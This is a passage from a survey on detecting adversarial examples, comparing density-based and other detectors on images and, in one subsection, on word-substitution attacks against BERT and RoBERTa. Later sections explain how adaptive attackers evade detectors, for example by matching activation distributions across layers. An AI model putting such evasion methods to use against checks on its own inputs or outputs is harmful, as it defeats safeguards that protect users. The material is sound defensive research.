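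Activations fall somewhere between tabular data and images, because a last layer often has hundreds or thousands of features but lacks the smoothness of neighbouring pixels. Kim and colleagues also tested their flow on embeddings, which are feature vectors from pretrained networks, for ten image and text datasets. The AUROC was 0.953 for CIFAR-10 embeddings, but only 0.584 for SVHN and 0.501 for film reviews. The other detectors also did poorly on those two, so the features may not have contained the necessary information. Attacked inputs can be even harder to detect. The flow that von Baußnern and colleagues fitted to activations did not give them lower likelihoods.

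## Results on perturbations the detector never saw

Zhang and colleagues proved that any detector fitted only to normal data must miss some kinds of outlier, but their proof does not show whether real attacks are among them. The simplest way to find out is to attack the classifier alone and then run the detector on the altered inputs. Attackers who ignore the detector are the easiest to catch, so a detector that misses them is of little use as a defence. Passing this test does not show that a detector can also catch attackers who know about it.

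### Early detection rates

*Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* gave some of the first figures in 2017. Its detector had an overall AUROC of 92.6% on MNIST, 90.2% on SVHN and 85.5% on CIFAR-10. The detector combined the kernel density of the last-layer features with the network's uncertainty, which it estimated by running the network 50 times with random units switched off and measuring how much the outputs varied.

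The researchers used examples of every attack in the test to train the regression that weights the two scores, so none of these attacks was unseen. The density score alone also separated attacked images from normal ones, but less well than the two scores combined.

In another respect, the test was stricter than most later ones. For each attack, the researchers also made an equal number of images with random noise of matching size and counted them as normal, so a detector that reacted to any kind of noise would have done badly.

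The table shows the CIFAR-10 results. JSMA and the version of the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW) in this test both change a few pixels by a large amount.

| Attack | Average Euclidean length | Network became less certain | AUROC of combined detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2.74 | 74.7% of images | 0.72 |
| BIM, stopped when the label changed | 0.48 | 83.4% | 0.81 |
| BIM, continued well past that point | 2.14 | 4.0% | 0.95 |
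| JSMA | 3.45 | 93.5% | 0.92 |
| CW | 2.70 | 92.9% | 0.92 |

The detector was worse at detecting FGSM perturbations than those from the BIM version that stopped early, even though the FGSM perturbations were almost six times as long. The size of a perturbation alone therefore doesn't determine whether a detector will detect it.

Under the longer BIM attack, the network was less certain about the attacked image than about the original in only 4% of cases. A detector based on uncertainty alone would have rated most of these images as more normal than the originals. The combined detector still worked because density was lower for the attacked image in nearly every case.

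### A flow fitted to street scenes

Von Baußnern and colleagues came closer to testing unseen perturbations with DAAIN, a detector they built in 2021. It monitors ESPNet, a small network that labels every pixel of a street photograph as road, person and so on. The photographs come from Cityscapes, a collection of 3,475 labelled images from 44 European cities. The researchers fitted the flow on the 2,975 training images, all unaltered.

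They then altered the test images in eight ways. Four were changes that could happen without an attacker, or at least without a clever one: shifted colours, fog, frost and turning the picture upside down. The other four were attacks:

- One-step FGSM tried to make the network see road, with a budget of 0.02.
- Five-step FGSM tried to make it see people, with a budget of 0.01.
- A second five-step attack, with the same smaller budget, aimed for the background class.
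- A universal perturbation added one fixed noise pattern to every image. Its makers compute such patterns without any training data, and this one came from a different network.

When von Baußnern and colleagues multiplied pairs of activations for a single image, each perturbation produced a distinct pattern of changes, which gave reason to expect the detector to succeed. But the flow's likelihood did not fall for the altered images, so the results below use scores based on the point z instead.

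In the next table, "success per pixel" measures how much the perturbation changed ESPNet's output, and the last column is FPR95 with anomalies as the positive class.

| Perturbation | Success per pixel | AUROC | Normal images flagged to catch 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upside down | 0.88 | 1.000 | 0.1% |
| Fog | 0.85 | 1.000 | 0.1% |
| Frost | 0.30 | 0.850 | 59.1% |
| One-step FGSM, "road" | 0.75 | 0.848 | 51.0% |
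| Shifted colours | 0.14 | 0.667 | 86.0% |
| Five-step FGSM, background | 0.73 | 0.574 | 87.0% |
| Universal perturbation | 0.36 | 0.568 | 87.8% |
| Five-step FGSM, "person" | 0.31 | 0.517 | 92.7% |

A detector that guesses at random flags 95% of normal images to catch 95% of attacks, so DAAIN was hardly better than guessing on three of the four attacks. Even on one-step FGSM, where it scored a respectable 0.848, it would have to flag half of all normal images. The researchers concede that this many false alarms might rule out direct use. DAAIN beat two simpler detectors based on ESPNet's confidence, but neither scored above 0.54 on any attack.

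With half the budget of the one-step attack, the multi-step attack did almost as much damage (0.73 against 0.75), and the detector barely detected it. Because the budgets differed, this comparison doesn't show that the extra steps made the attack harder to detect.

Von Baußnern and colleagues set a separate threshold for each of the eight perturbations. The AUROCs don't depend on these thresholds, but nobody knows how one fixed threshold would have performed on all eight.

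Choosing the best configuration for each perturbation and metric probably inflated the results less than it seems. The eight AUROCs in the table average 0.753, the same as the average for the best single configuration, and the FPR95 averages also match. One configuration may well have produced all the results.

However, that configuration was chosen using results on the altered images. In the researchers' comparison of scoring methods, the histogram score averaged 0.723 over all eight perturbations, against 0.673 for the sum of squares and 0.567 for Mahalanobis distance. A designer who had only normal images could easily have chosen Mahalanobis distance, so 0.753 is an optimistic estimate of how this approach would perform on a new perturbation.

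### Sixteen detectors, four attacks

Unlike the DAAIN paper, which tests its own detector, Lorenz and colleagues tested sixteen detectors built by others, most of them designed to recognise new classes. The attacks were PGD, FGSM, DeepFool and a masked version of PGD that confines the noise to a rectangle. The table gives the AUROC of five detectors on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

| Detector | What it measures | PGD | FGSM | DeepFool |
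|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | Distance of features from the nearest class mean | 99.95% | 52.93% | 49.18% |
| KNN | Distance to the nearest normal features | 55.74% | 68.43% | 58.09% |
| ViM | Features and outputs together | 5.16% | 71.31% | 59.88% |
| MLS | The network's largest raw output | 0.12% | 74.16% | 63.37% |
| GRAM | Correlations between features | 0.07% | 59.67% | 55.04% |

The Mahalanobis detector was almost perfect on PGD but no better than chance on DeepFool, so anyone who tested it only on PGD would have thought the problem was solved.

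MLS did far worse than chance on PGD. Its score of 0.12% means that it rated an attacked image as more suspicious than a clean one in only about one pair in 830. Several other detectors that rely on the network's confidence also scored below 1% on PGD.

This happens because PGD maximises the classifier's loss, which keeps growing after the label has changed, as long as the wrong class pulls further ahead of the right one. PGD therefore spends its remaining steps raising the network's confidence in the wrong class. MLS treats a large output as a sign of a familiar image, so it scores the attacked images as more familiar than real photographs. *Out of Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure* (Botschen, 2025) likewise describes adversarial examples as inputs that resemble normal data and cause confident mistakes. The 4% figure for the longer BIM attack was an early sign of the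 same effect.

Reversing the score would raise the AUROC of MLS to 99.88% on PGD but lower it to 25.84% on FGSM and 36.63% on DeepFool, because those two attacks tend to leave the network less confident than usual. Flagging both unusually high and unusually low outputs would catch attacks that produce extreme outputs but miss those that end up in the normal range between them. An attack that raises confidence in the wrong class from low to very high must pass through that range on the way.

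The Mahalanobis detector may have missed DeepFool because that attack stops at the decision boundary, when the image's features have moved only a short way. PGD continues past the boundary and can move the features far from every class mean. This does not explain the poor result on FGSM, which always uses its whole perturbation budget. FGSM's single step may not move the features very far. FGSM also fools the classifier less often, and a failed attack may leave the features close to where they began.

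Confining the noise to a rectangle made the attack look less conspicuously normal to the detectors, but they were still not useful. MLS rose from 0.12% to 10.65% and ViM from 5.16% to 24.51%.

The dataset mattered as much as the detector. On PGD, MLS scored 39.65% on CIFAR-10 and 24.43% on CIFAR-100, and its performance collapsed on ImageNet. Results on small images are therefore a poor guide to how these detectors behave on larger ones. The likely reason is that an ImageNet picture at the usual 224 × 224 resolution has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR picture, so the same limit per value allows a perturbation seven times as large in L2 norm.

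### Detectors designed to be attack-agnostic

Lorenz and colleagues mostly tested detectors built for another purpose. Detectors designed specifically to catch attacks without training on any do considerably better.

Cheng, Hussein and colleagues (2022), in *Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Detection*, start from the observation that faint noise is easiest to see where clean images hardly vary. They find the directions in pixel space along which the training images vary least and measure each new image along 32 of them. Suppose clean images have variance λ along one such direction v. If the perturbation Δx is independent of the image, then

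variance of attacked images ≤ λ + average of (Δx · v)² ≤ λ + ‖Δx‖².

If the variance λ along a direction is 0.001 and the perturbation adds 0.004, the variance becomes five times as large. Where λ is 10, the same addition would be impossible to notice. This calculation assumes that the perturbation is independent of the image, which is doubtful because an attacker computes the perturbation from the image. Still, adversarial perturbations raised the measured variance along directions with small λ much more than random noise did, which supports the idea.

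Their second measurement is the curvature of the classifier's loss around the input. For a CIFAR-10 image, the matrix of second derivatives has about 9.4 million entries (3,072²), so they sum the absolute values into one number. They do the same for activations inside the network, which gives 13 curvature values. HEAD, the full detector, takes these values and the 32 pixel measurements as input. An ordinary density estimator or a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around normal data, then produces the anomaly score.

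The table gives AUROCs on CIFAR-10 for HEAD and four alternatives, all fitted to clean images. The one-pixel attack can change a single pixel by any amount.

| Measurements and scoring method | PGD | DeepFool | CW | One pixel | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEAD, kernel density | 1.000 | 0.846 | 0.943 | 0.825 | 0.989 |
| Mahalanobis, kernel density | 0.896 | 0.603 | 0.587 | 0.578 | 0.966 |
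| Mahalanobis, one-class SVM | 0.880 | 0.852 | 0.837 | 0.668 | 0.989 |
| LID, kernel density | 0.610 | 0.654 | 0.656 | 0.615 | 0.971 |
| 32 directions of greatest variation, kernel density | 0.501 | 0.501 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.501 |

The control in the last row uses the directions along which clean images vary most. These directions describe the overall picture well, but they detect attacks no better than guessing. A density model can therefore capture what images look like and still contain no information about attacks.

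Almost every detector caught AutoAttack examples easily, although AutoAttack is among the strongest attacks on classifiers. Cheng and colleagues suspect that it leaves more traces because it combines several attacks. A simpler explanation is that its perturbation budget was 0.3, compared with 8/255 for PGD, so it could change each value almost ten times as much.

The two Mahalanobis rows use the same measurements, but replacing the kernel density with a one-class SVM raised the AUROC on DeepFool from 0.603 to 0.852. On CIFAR-100, the same change raised the AUROC on DeepFool from 0.535 to 0.816 but lowered it on PGD from 0.845 to 0.708. The choice between two standard methods thus determined which attacks the detector missed, and a designer with only clean images would have no way to know that.

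In *Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Detection*, HEAD's average AUROC over eight attacks was 0.949 on CIFAR-10 and 0.897 on CIFAR-100. For SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, one version of the paper gives an average of 0.946, while the conference abstract gives 0.979. The eight individual results average 0.979, so the abstract is probably right.

These results are strong, but HEAD is attack-tuned rather than normal-only, because Cheng and colleagues searched over its settings and reported the best performance. They also justified their choice of directions with plots in which PGD images separated clearly from clean ones. Researchers can fit a detector to clean data and still design it around attacks they already know.

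*Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples via Random Subspace Analysis*, by Drenkow, Fendley and Burlina, sets up a detector using only clean images and without estimating a density. The detector takes the network's last-layer features, 512 numbers in the smaller networks, and combines them into 16 using random weights. It then finds the class whose average is closest to the image in that smaller space. It does this with eight sets of random weights and checks how often the same class wins. Clean images should usually give the same class, while attacked images should be more likely to give different ones, because an attack changes some features and leaves others alone.

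On CIFAR-10 and a dataset of house numbers, this method scored between about 0.92 and 0.98 on every untargeted attack. On mini-ImageNet, whose images are larger and more varied, it scored between 0.74 and 0.79 on attacks that use the network's gradients.

Targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong label, were harder to detect. On CIFAR-10 the AUROC fell to between 0.86 and 0.89 for PGD, JSMA and CW, and to about 0.52 for FGSM. The test included only successful attacks, and FGSM seldom reaches a randomly chosen label because it takes a single step, so its result may be based on a small number of unusual images. Even so, an AUROC of 0.52 is close to chance, whereas the same detector easily caught untargeted FGSM.

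This paper's comparison with Mahalanobis distance is less informative than it looks, because Drenkow and colleagues gave every detector only about 400 clean images. Without attack data, the Mahalanobis detector scored close to 0.5 on many attacks. But a shared covariance matrix fitted to 400 images in ten classes can describe at most 390 directions, too few for 512 features. With ten times as many clean images, the Mahalanobis detector scored between 0.83 and 0.90 on the same kinds of attack, while LID stayed near chance. A detector fitted only to normal data can apparently fail because it has too little of it, and normal data is usually much easier to get than examples of future attacks.

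The test also left out clean images that the classifier had mislabelled. Such images probably lie close to several classes, so the random projections would often give conflicting results for them. In real use they would add false alarms that the published AUROCs don't reflect.

Labels such as "attack-agnostic" do not reliably show how much a detector depends on known attacks. *A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison* (2025) lists random subspace analysis as attack-specific, although Drenkow and colleagues calibrated it only on clean images. It lists detection by Mahalanobis distance as attack-agnostic, although the full method of Lee and colleagues learns its layer weights from abnormal examples. The paper's own detector also draws on known attacks, because it builds on the observation that a compressed copy of a network reacts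 differently to adversarial noise.

### Word substitutions

Word-substitution attacks replace words with others of similar meaning until a text classifier changes its answer. They replace whole words because an attacker can't add faint noise to discrete text. Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, built a benchmark from four such attacks and tested detectors for BERT and RoBERTa, two widely used language models. The texts were long film reviews (IMDB), short film reviews (SST-2), restaurant reviews (Yelp) and news items (AG-News).

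Their own detector fits a Gaussian to each class in the model's last-layer features. A plain Gaussian works poorly here because some of the 768 features are almost redundant. Along certain directions the estimated variance is about 10⁻¹², and since the density formula divides by the variance, a trivial deviation in one of those directions can outweigh the deviations in all the others.

Robust density estimation (RDE) makes two corrections. It first applies a nonlinear transformation to the features and keeps the 100 directions along which normal texts vary most. It then fits each Gaussian to the most tightly clustered subset containing just over half of the examples, so that a few unusual texts can't distort the estimate.

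Yoo and colleagues compared RDE with a plain Gaussian, with perplexity (how improbable the text is under the language model GPT-2) and with FGWS, which looks for rare words. The table gives AUROCs for two attacks on BERT. TextFooler replaces words with others of similar meaning, and BAE uses BERT itself to suggest words that fit the context.

| Detector | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BAE | SST-2, TextFooler | SST-2, BAE |
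|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDE | 0.977 | 0.969 | 0.877 | 0.810 |
| Plain Gaussian | 0.945 | 0.937 | 0.798 | 0.768 |
| Rare words (FGWS) | 0.871 | 0.709 | 0.736 | 0.603 |
| GPT-2 perplexity | 0.769 | 0.673 | 0.731 | 0.670 |

Perplexity is the closest equivalent to PixelDefend's score, because both come from autoregressive models of the raw input. It was a much weaker detector than a Gaussian fitted to the classifier's features. An unusual word raises a sentence's perplexity even when it doesn't affect the classifier, whereas a successful attack has to change the features the classifier uses.

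HEAD keeps the directions in which normal data vary least because pixel noise shows up there, while RDE discards them because they make its estimate unstable. Both choices worked, so the value of these directions depends on whether the data are good enough to estimate such small variation.

RDE used the same settings throughout and no attack examples, while Yoo and colleagues tuned FGWS separately for each attack. RDE still had the higher AUROC in 29 of 30 combinations of text, attack and model, and was 0.001 lower in the other.

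RDE was weakest on short texts. With the threshold set to flag 10% of genuine texts, RDE on BERT caught 96.6% of TextFooler attacks on IMDB, where the median review is 161 words long, but only 48.0% of BAE attacks on SST-2, where the median is 16. Yoo and colleagues think length may be responsible, though the two datasets differ in other ways too.

The benchmark leaves out attacks that failed to change the classifier's answer. Yoo and colleagues point out that a real attacker often can't check beforehand whether an attack works, and so would send some that fail. Failed attacks may be harder to detect, but missing them does less harm.

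### How much attack examples help

The table sets these detectors side by side. "Best" and "worst" are the AUROCs on the attack that each detector found easiest and hardest.

| Detector and test | Use of attack examples | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density plus uncertainty, CIFAR-10 | To weight the scores | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| DAAIN, street scenes | To choose settings and thresholds | 0.85 | 0.52 |
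| HEAD, CIFAR-10 | To choose settings | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| FGWS, film reviews, BERT | To set a cut-off for each attack | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Random subspaces, CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | None in calibration | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| RDE, film reviews, BERT | None | 0.99 | 0.81 |

The rows can't be ranked because their data and attacks differ. They show that using attack examples is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good result. The gap between best and worst is wide in most rows, so an average over attacks is a poor summary. A security team would want to know the worst figure, and testing another attack would probably lower it.

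Comparisons within a single paper are more reliable. Cheng and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on attacked images, using the same measurements as their detectors trained only on normal images. The classifiers did better with all three sets of measurements, so attack examples help when the test uses the same attacks. HEAD lost less than the others when trained without attack examples.

That advantage disappeared in a second test, where Cheng and colleagues made the attacks on one network and used them against another. On CIFAR-10, detectors trained on attacked images had an average AUROC of 0.742 with Mahalanobis measurements and 0.717 with LID, while HEAD, fitted only to clean images, reached 0.914. The attacks were of familiar types, but making them on a different network was enough to make the trained detectors less effective. HEAD's result for DeepFool also fell, from 0.846 to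 0.590. DeepFool perturbations are so small that many may not have fooled the second network, in which case missing them did no harm.

Raghuram and colleagues reached a similar result with their neighbour-count detector, which was trained only on normal images. In almost every test, including PGD with a perturbation budget of only 1/255, it beat Mahalanobis and LID detectors that had been trained on attacks. Part of its strength is that it checks both whether an image is unusual for its predicted class and whether it would be ordinary for another class. If an attacker alters a cat image so that the classifier labels it "dog", the image should be unusual for a dog but fairly normal for a cat. This helps with small perturbations, which leave traces of the original class.

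For images of new classes, however, Raghuram and colleagues had to drop the second question, because such images needn't resemble any known class. A user would therefore have to know which kind of anomaly to expect, or run both versions and accept more false alarms. The Mahalanobis detector did better in those tests, after training on outliers from classes that didn't appear in them. Examples of some new classes apparently help a detector recognise others, but it is less clear that examples of one attack help as much with the next.

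These comparisons may be biased, because in each one the researchers' own normal-only detector beat attack-trained detectors that they had adapted. Lorenz and colleagues had no detector of their own to favour in their tests, and their results were much worse.

### Which perturbations get caught

The size of a perturbation's effect on a model's output is a poor predictor of whether a detector will flag it. In the DAAIN tests, frost and the "person" attack changed ESPNet's output by about the same amount (0.30 and 0.31), but the detector's AUROC was 0.850 for frost and 0.517 for the attack. Frost covers the image with a pattern unlike anything in the training images. The attack needs a much smaller change to get the same effect because that change is chosen for its influence on the output.

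Larger perturbations tend to be easier to detect, provided that the kind of attack stays the same. HEAD caught almost all attacks at 8/255, where a perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image can have a Euclidean length of up to 1.74, but it caught fewer of DeepFool's smaller perturbations. The rule does not hold across different attacks, since the 2017 detector missed long FGSM perturbations more often than short BIM ones.

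Where the attack stops matters at least as much, but the effect depends on the detector. If an attack continues well past the decision boundary, a detector that measures distance in feature space can catch it, but one that measures confidence will score the input as exceptionally normal. An attack that stops at the boundary gives both detectors little signal. Borji's experiment with large, visible changes found the same split between distance and confidence.

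Detection also depends on whether the perturbation affects what the detector measures. On IMDB, RDE detected the stricter version of TextFooler with an AUROC of 0.987, slightly higher than for the ordinary version, although the stricter attack must stay closer to the original meaning. Its substitutions were harder to notice in the text but no harder to detect in BERT's features, which RDE uses. The rare-word detector's AUROC fell from 0.871 to 0.784 because the stricter attack has less freedom to use unusual words.

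None of these properties shows whether a perturbation is a deliberate attack. DAAIN detected fog and upside-down streets perfectly, but its performance was close to chance on the attacks with the smaller budget. In a car, a detector like this would mostly flag bad weather. That might be useful, since fog also badly disrupted ESPNet, but an operator could not take the absence of an alarm as evidence that nobody was interfering with the camera.

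## Attackers who know the detector

The attackers in the previous section were only trying to fool the classifier. An adaptive attacker also knows about the detector and designs the attack around it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is complete and limited only by the threat model, such as a perturbation budget. If the designers then change the defence, they have to face a new attack designed for that version.

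### A second target

Let f be the classifier, s the detector's anomaly score and τ its threshold. For an image x with true label y, an ordinary attacker looks for an x′ within the budget such that f(x′) ≠ y. An adaptive attacker looks for an x′ such that

f(x′) ≠ y and s(x′) ≤ τ.

The detector rules out some of the images that fool the classifier, but it is secure only if it rules out all of them. A test with PGD or DeepFool can't establish this, because it covers only the images that one procedure finds, and those may be unusual in ways that other successful adversarial images are not.

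Most density scores are differentiable, so an attacker can follow the detector's gradient as well as the classifier's. The detector's gradient shows whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would make the image look more normal. A linear approximation can estimate how much larger a perturbation must be to evade the detector too. Suppose that near x the classifier's loss rises fastest in one direction and the anomaly score in another, with an angle θ between them. A perturbation that leaves the score unchanged must be perpendicular to the score's direction, and it needs 1/sin θ times the Euclidean length to raise the loss by the same amount. The perturbation has to be 15% longer if cos θ is 0.5, and 2.3 times as long if cos θ is 0.9. But two unrelated directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions are almost perpendicular, in which case evading the detector requires almost no extra length.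 A detector is hard to evade only if its score tends to rise whenever the label changes.

Real classifiers and detectors are nonlinear, so this is only a rough guide. It also leaves out attackers who don't use gradients, some of whom are more dangerous.

### Ten detectors in 2017

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers against attackers with three levels of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker is unaware of the detector. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the detector's type and training method, but not its parameters. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the parameters too.

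Six of the ten detectors were significantly less effective than their designers had believed, even against the zero-knowledge attacker, because the original tests had used weak attacks. All ten failed against the perfect-knowledge attacker. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and the other two helped only on simple datasets.

Carlini and Wagner measured robustness by the average Euclidean length of the perturbations they needed. The table gives some of their results on MNIST.

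| Defence | Average perturbation that evades it |
|---|---|
| None | 2.05 |
| Extra "adversarial" class, trained on attacks | 2.26 |
| Separate network trained to spot attacks | 2.31 |
| Uncertainty, with random units switched off | 3.68 |
| Kernel density | 3.81 |

The two trained networks caught about 98% of attacks when the attacker ignored them. An attacker who took them into account always succeeded, with perturbations only 10% to 13% larger than for an unprotected network.

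Kernel density, the detector from *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, did much better on MNIST. It caught the zero-knowledge attacks, and evading it took perturbations nearly twice as large, enough for people to begin noticing something wrong with the digits. Carlini and Wagner suggest that the detector is in effect a nearest-neighbour classifier on the network's features, and similar classifiers were already known to be fairly robust on MNIST.

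On CIFAR-10, the same detector failed even against an attack not designed to evade it. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen label, gave the image a higher density than the original in 80% of cases. The paper that introduced the detector had reported that density fell for most attacked images, but those images were made with FGSM and BIM. The direction in which density moves therefore seems to depend on the attack, whereas the detector assumes that density falls.

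Another of the ten detectors relied on a peculiarity of MNIST. It looked at the directions in which normal images vary least, where attacked digits stood out clearly. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the border of the image, which is black in almost every genuine digit but slightly grey after an attack. An attacker can leave those pixels unchanged, and they found no such difference on CIFAR-10. HEAD, which did well on CIFAR-10 against fixed attacks, relies partly on similar measurements. These look open to the same evasion, since an attacker who knows the 32 directions can try to avoid them and still has more than 3,000 others to use.

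### Defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

The share of new defences that their designers tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined thirteen defences from leading conferences. They got past all thirteen, even though almost all had already been through such a test. Twelve of the thirteen teams behind the defences replied and confirmed the results.

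Four of the defences show what can go wrong with a detector:

| Defence on CIFAR-10 | What triggers rejection | After the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| *The Odds Are Odd* | Outputs that shift unusually under random noise | No attacks detected |
| *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* | Instability under noise, or too great a distance from the decision boundary | 0% accuracy, no attacks detected |
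| Generative classifier on network features | Unusual class probabilities | Every attack succeeds |
| *GAT* | Low score from a detector for the predicted class | 11% or 37% robust accuracy, depending on the version |

*The Odds Are Odd* claimed to detect 71.4% of attacks at 8/255. Its detector relies on the overconfidence that PGD produces and on the tendency of minimal attacks to stop so close to the decision boundary that a little noise changes the label. Tramèr and colleagues avoided both signs by making images whose outputs resembled those of a clean image from another class. The detector caught 17% of these. A version with ten sources of noise caught only 10%, because running more checks at the same overall false alarm rate requires making each one less sensitive. Once the attack also accounted for the noise, both detection rates fell to zero, below the false alarm rate on clean images.

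*Turning a Weakness into a Strength* proposed a detector meant to withstand attackers who know how it works. It uses two checks, and moving an image away from the decision boundary to pass one makes it more likely to fail the other. But some adversarial images pass both. The paper's adaptive test missed them partly because it tried to satisfy four goals at once, and partly because its version of PGD left out a standard step. One clue in the published results was that PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with one common loss function and over 32% with another, although the two usually give almost the same result.

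The most instructive case is a defence that seemed to have done everything right. Yin, Kolouri and Rohde (2019), in *GAT*, trained one detector for each class to tell clean images of that class from attacked images of all the others. They interpret each detector's raw output z_k(x) as an unnormalised density,

p(x | k) = exp(z_k(x)) / Z_k,

where Z_k is a constant that nobody can compute but that isn't needed for ranking images. The training uses attacks aimed at the detectors themselves, so the method is attack-trained. Yin and colleagues reported that it could withstand adaptive attacks, and that the average perturbation needed to beat it was 5.65 on MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. The previous bests they cite, 3.68 and 1.1, match Carlini and Wagner's figures for the uncertainty detector.

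Tramèr and colleagues expected this defence to hold, but they found a flaw in how it had been tested. In the version with a separate classifier, an attacker has to get past only the detector for the class that the classifier predicts. The original attack tried to raise the scores of all the wrong classes' detectors, which wasted much of its budget. An attack with a better objective cut robust accuracy at 8/255 from 30% to 11%, with 5% of clean images rejected. Accuracy for the version that uses the detectors themselves as the classifier fell from 55% to 37%, which is less than ordinary adversarial training achieves without a detector.

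Still, further attempts hardly lowered the 37% figure. Of the four defences, only the one trained on attacks against its own detectors kept any meaningful robustness.

### One attack for many detectors

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that an adaptive attack must be designed by hand for each defence. Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022) tried to build a general attack in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*. Many detectors rely on attacked images producing unusual activations, so the method creates a set of images that fool the classifier but have activations that follow the same distribution as those of normal images.

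Matching normal images at a single layer was not enough, because other layers could still reveal the attack. In a CIFAR-10 network, images that looked normal at the fifth layer were detected in every trial at the fourteenth. When Kaya and colleagues matched all the layers together, 97% of the images still fooled the classifier, and a test on 100 of them detected the attack at most 3% of the time at any layer. Detectors that combine several layers are therefore harder to evade by accident, but they may not stop an attacker who deliberately matches all of those layers.

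They used the images to test four published detectors that judge one input at a time. For each detector, the table gives the share of normal images it must flag to catch 95% of attacks, and the AUROC over false positive rates below 20%, rescaled so that 0.5 is chance.

| Detector | PGD: flagged | PGD: partial AUROC | General attack: flagged | General attack: partial AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 40% | 0.75 | 95% | 0.53 |
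| Mixture of Gaussians per class | 34% | 0.77 | 92% | 0.61 |
| *The Odds Are Odd* | 56% | 0.71 | 88% | 0.65 |
| Neighbour counts (Raghuram and colleagues) | 83% | 0.62 | 90% | 0.60 |

Performance fell most for the two density detectors. Kaya and colleagues describe all these results as near chance, which is fair for kernel density but overstates the attack's success against *The Odds Are Odd*. The attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed by hand did better against that detector. The neighbour-count detector's performance could not fall much further because it was already poor against PGD in this test, although it did well against another standard attack.

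The fifth detector, SAMMD, tests whether the features of a whole batch of images come from the same distribution as those of normal images. It detected standard attacks perfectly from batches of 30 to 50. Against the general attack on the same network, it flagged only 6% of batches of 300, barely more than its 5% false alarm rate. With 2,000 attacked images, half to tune the test and half to run it, its detection rate rose to 78%. A large enough sample therefore does reveal a difference, but the single-image detectors could not use one to recover. SAMMD also assumes that a batch is either entirely normal or entirely adversarial, and a defender who can collect 2,000 attacked images with no normal ones mixed in has already solved most of the detection problem.

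An adversarially trained classifier made the attack harder. With changes of up to 0.03 per pixel value (close to 8/255), the attack succeeded on 42% of images instead of 97%, and SAMMD caught 37% of batches of 300. This suggests that a detector benefits from a robust classifier, which has to provide some of the security people look for in the detector.

### Adaptive tests in 2025 and 2026

Adaptive tests have since become routine in papers on new detectors. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), which looks for inconsistencies between layers, includes an attacker with full knowledge of both classifier and detector. *GraphRectify* (2026), which presents a method for moving detectors from one network to another, ends its evaluation with attacks that target the classifier and detector together. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds a detector-aware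 test to its results on fixed attacks. *Learning to Verify* (2026) recommends attacking each detector directly, checking that the perturbations stay within the limit, and reporting how often the attacks succeed, so that a detector doesn't appear strong only because the attack was weak.

These are all tests by the people who built the detector, and tests of that kind are exactly what Tramèr and colleagues found wanting. The details matter a great deal. *USAD* (2026) presents another detector that compares sets of images, and tests it on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with an attack that maximises

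(sum of the classifier's losses over all images) − (detector's statistic).

The formula has no weight to balance the two terms, so one may dominate the other. Kaya and colleagues used a similar combination and found that the weight mattered. SAMMD caught 20% of batches of 300 when the detection term had a weight of 1, 6% at a weight of 32, and only 0.3% at 128, although at 128 the attack fooled the classifier on just 58% of images. *USAD* also takes its strategy from Gao and colleagues, who developed SAMMD and had judged it secure on the basis of that strategy. A good result for a new detector under the same strategy would be useful, but it would be more convincing after someone other than the detector's developers had tried to break it.

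### Classifiers built from densities

So far the detector has been added to an ordinary classifier. A generative classifier uses the same densities for both classification and detection. It models each class separately, assigns an image to the class under which the image is most likely, and can reject an image that is unlikely under every class. An attacker then has to make the image a plausible member of the wrong class, which ought to require a visible change.

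On MNIST it more or less does. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, trained a variational autoencoder for each digit. To score an image x under class c, their system searches for the short code z whose generated image G_c(z) comes closest to it:

log-density of x under c ≈ max over z of [ −‖G_c(z) − x‖² / 2σ² − penalty(z) ] + constant,

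where the penalty is larger for unusual codes. A perturbation of length ε can't change the distance from x to any generated image by more than ε, so the scores can't jump. From this Schott and colleagues estimated a guaranteed distance, on average 0.69, within which no perturbation can change the label. The attacks they tried needed a median of 2.3. The guarantee assumes that the search over codes finds the best match, which they checked with extra sampling but couldn't prove.

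The next table gives the accuracy after the most effective of many attacks on each image. "Binary" is a version that first rounds every pixel to black or white. The adversarially trained network is from Mądry and colleagues.

| Limit on the perturbation | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained | Generative | Generative, binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length 1.5 | 8% | 35% | 80% | 39% |
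| Change of 0.3 per pixel | 0% | 88% | 8% | 77% |
| 12 pixels changed | 19% | 0% | 78% | 82% |

Adversarial training protected well only against the kind of perturbation used in training. The generative classifier was trained without any attacks and resisted two kinds of perturbation well, and many of the images that did fool it looked to people like something between two digits. But neither version was strong in every row, and rounding pixels to black or white makes sense only for images that are already nearly black and white. Schott and colleagues concede that their system's structure blocks the computation of gradients, which may have weakened some of the attacks, although they designed one specially for it.

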